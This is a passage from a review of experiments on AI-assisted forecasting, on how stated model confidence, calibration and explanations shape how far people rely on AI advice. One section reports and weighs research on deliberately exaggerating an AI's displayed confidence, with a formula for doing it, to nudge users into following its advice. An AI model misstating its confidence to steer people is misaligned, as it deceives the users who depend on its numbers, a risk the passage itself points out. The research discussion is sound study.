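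Forecasts can also express uncertainty as a range of outcomes. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson, in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, note that ranges should in theory help managers more than single numbers. But *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* warns that such scenarios can make people's demand forecasts and production decisions worse.

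### Forecasting with a good or an overconfident assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether language models help people forecast. They asked 991 people in November 2023 to predict six quantities for the end of the year, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

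Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved people's forecasts. The average error, in standardized units, was 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant.

The result depended heavily on a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without it, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. But the researchers excluded that question after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

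When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the overconfident assistant's forecasts were much worse than the superforecasting assistant's. They were further from the truth on all six questions, and overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Users of the overconfident assistant must have ignored or corrected much of its output, or benefited from something other than its numbers.

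The trial can't isolate the effect of calibration because the two assistants differed in their forecasts as well as their confidence. The control group also had a weaker model, so some of the benefit may have come from general help with reasoning.

More recent evidence also suggests that the user matters. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams working alone with 14 teams that could use one of four language models. People's abilities predicted accuracy, but the models' benchmark scores did not. But with only three or four teams per model, the study could easily have missed a real difference between models.

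### The confidence people read into an answer

A model can have well-calibrated probabilities internally and still mislead people if its wording doesn't convey them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people and models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generations. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, without seeing its internal probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

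Those internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discrimination.

The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then selected those whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these explanations, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better, but their own answers were no more accurate.

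The type of decision probably explains why. Someone who knows little about physics may do best to choose a model's answer even when it has only a 40% chance of being right, because she has no better alternative. Knowing that probability doesn't change her choice. The road manager uses the probability to decide whether to act, so conveying it accurately could be worth much more.

Newer studies show that people can also trust AI too little, especially when they already have an answer in mind:

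- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer, although the researchers had told them it was historically right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.
- In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether strangers in photographs were over 21. Someone 50 points more confident in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 14 percentage points less weight.
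- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Calibrating the predictions people see may not change their behavior much. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and 175 people whether they would approve loans. Recalibrating the model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People's answers followed the predictions about as closely as before.

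### The case for deliberately exaggerated advice

If people underuse good advice, an AI that overstates its confidence might help them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) gives the strongest evidence for this. Participants answered a two-choice question, saw advice with a confidence level and could then revise their answer. For the advice, the researchers used the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated, instead of a real AI model.

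| | Person alone | Person after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income from census data | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People changed their responses only about half the time, so they ended up less accurate than the advice. A simple formula shows why exaggeration could help. If a person is right with probability h, the advice is right with probability m, and the person adopts the advice on a random share a of questions, then

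final accuracy = h + a(m − h)

If h is 70%, m is 90% and a is 0.5, the person is right 80% of the time. If more confident advice raises a to 0.6, the person is right 82% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues modeled people's behavior in more detail, first predicting whether someone would respond to the advice and then by how much. They used this model to find the best way to exaggerate confidence:

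displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and p is the confidence in the recommended answer. If α and β were both 1, a confidence of 72% would appear as 87%.

The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a UK follow-up with 50 people per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined US and UK data.

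People's confidence in the right answer also rose, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit. The researchers averaged confidence, counting it as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. As with the linear penalty described earlier, anyone who is right more often than not can score higher on this measure by exaggerating their confidence.

The same argument applies to predictions of size. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a single AI's recommendation an estimated weight of 0.55 to 0.65 in their final forecasts. Suppose a trader starts from the consensus and moves 60% of the way towards a model's forecast. If the model correctly predicts a surprise of +0.3, she will settle on +0.18. The model would have to predict +0.5 for her to settle on +0.3.

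*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) suggests that miscalibration can also help people learn. In the study, 300 people estimated the probability that images showed blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. They practiced first with the right answers and then with one of three kinds of AI output: yes-or-no calls, overly cautious probabilities or recalibrated ones. The goal was to improve people's own judgment, which may require different AI output from giving them advice to act on directly.

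### How far exaggeration can help

The gain depends on the advice being better than the user's own judgment. In the formula, raising a lowers accuracy when m is below h. If the advice were right only 60% of the time, the accuracy of the person in the example would fall from 65% to 64%. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose tasks where the advice was generally more accurate than individual participants, and they did not test experts. They also say their method can mislead people and is not yet suitable for practical use.

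Their accuracy measure is a hit rate, so it also fits users whose threshold is near one half. Suppose the chance of freezing is 28% and the model predicts "no frost" with 72% confidence. The formula with α and β at 1 would raise that confidence to 87%. A road manager would then see a 13% chance of freezing and leave the roads unsalted, at an expected cost of $1,680 instead of $1,000.

Users may also learn to discount the exaggeration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answers were right. Each participant made 50 judgments and saw the correct answer after each one.

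| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 judgments | Accuracy, last 10 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, where high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. People therefore seem to find it easier to correct a forecaster who exaggerates consistently, like forecaster B in the six-release example, than one who points the wrong way, like forecaster A.

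Li and Steyvers describe what people learn with

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

After each answer, people adjust b, their general trust in the AI, and w, their sensitivity to its confidence. These two values adjust the AI's confidence in the same form as Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggeration, so a user who learns the right values can undo the exaggeration.

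The finding also weakens the case for calibration, because people who can correct a model's confidence need calibrated numbers less. But the experiment made learning unusually easy, because feedback was immediate and the confidence levels were so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Someone using monthly inflation forecasts would need more than four years to see fifty releases, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that period.

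A developer who still wants to exaggerate can change only the confidence that people see and leave the forecast itself calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues' method already works this way. Nizri and colleagues did something similar, using research on how people perceive probabilities. According to the curve they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% feels like about 17%, so they displayed an 80% chance as more than 90%. People's actions followed the calibrated forecasts significantly more closely with this correction than without it. Nizri and colleagues did not compare how much money people made with each version, so closer agreement may not have meant better decisions.

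The right adjustment can vary by setting. Nizri and colleagues' correction would show a 20% chance of freezing as about 13%, on the assumption that people overestimate small probabilities. The students in the road-salting game already took too little action at around 20%, so this display would probably have made their decisions worse. An adjusted number could also cause errors when someone copies it into a spreadsheet or trading program. Keeping the original forecast available would let those users act on the calibrated value.

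### Calibration that fits the user's own confidence

A perfectly calibrated forecast can mislead people who have information of their own. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a card is red. In half of these cases, the user leans towards red and the true chance is 50%. In the other half, she leans towards black and the true chance of red is 70%. The AI is calibrated because the card is red in 60% of cases overall. But its forecast makes her more confident in red when the odds are even, and she may stick with black when red is much more likely.

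*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) gives a condition that rules this out. If the user and the AI are both at least as confident of an event in one case as in another, the event should be at least as likely in the first case. The alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, and it is 0.2 in the card example.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards people saw so that the alignment error ranged from 0.06 to 0.20.

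When people's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers then used data from 302 of the participants to recalibrate the AI separately for different levels of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the worst-aligned setting, this reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but increased the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when people's first guess was the best one but weak when it was not.

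To use this method, a developer would have to ask users for their own estimate before showing them the forecast, and collect enough outcomes to recalibrate for each level of confidence. That may be practical with a bank's analysts, who make similar forecasts every month, but not with someone who asks a chatbot a single question.

### Small stakes and quick feedback

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. A student who made the best possible salting decisions would have earned about $5 to $10. Nizri and colleagues' loan officers gained or lost at most 10 cents per decision, and Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct judgment. People may read a probability more carefully when their savings depend on it, or they may panic after a large loss and stop using the forecasts.

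*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) used a more realistic task in which people chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after seeing an AI's recommendation. Its first measure was how far they moved towards the recommendation, which doesn't show whether they would retire with more money.

None of these experiments gave investors or companies the same economic forecast in different forms (a direction, a size or a probability) and then followed their decisions over months with substantial sums at stake. In the closest one, the road-salting game, people made better decisions with probabilities than with recommendations. But the program that made those recommendations used the exact costs, and a general-purpose AI model would usually have to rely on guesses.
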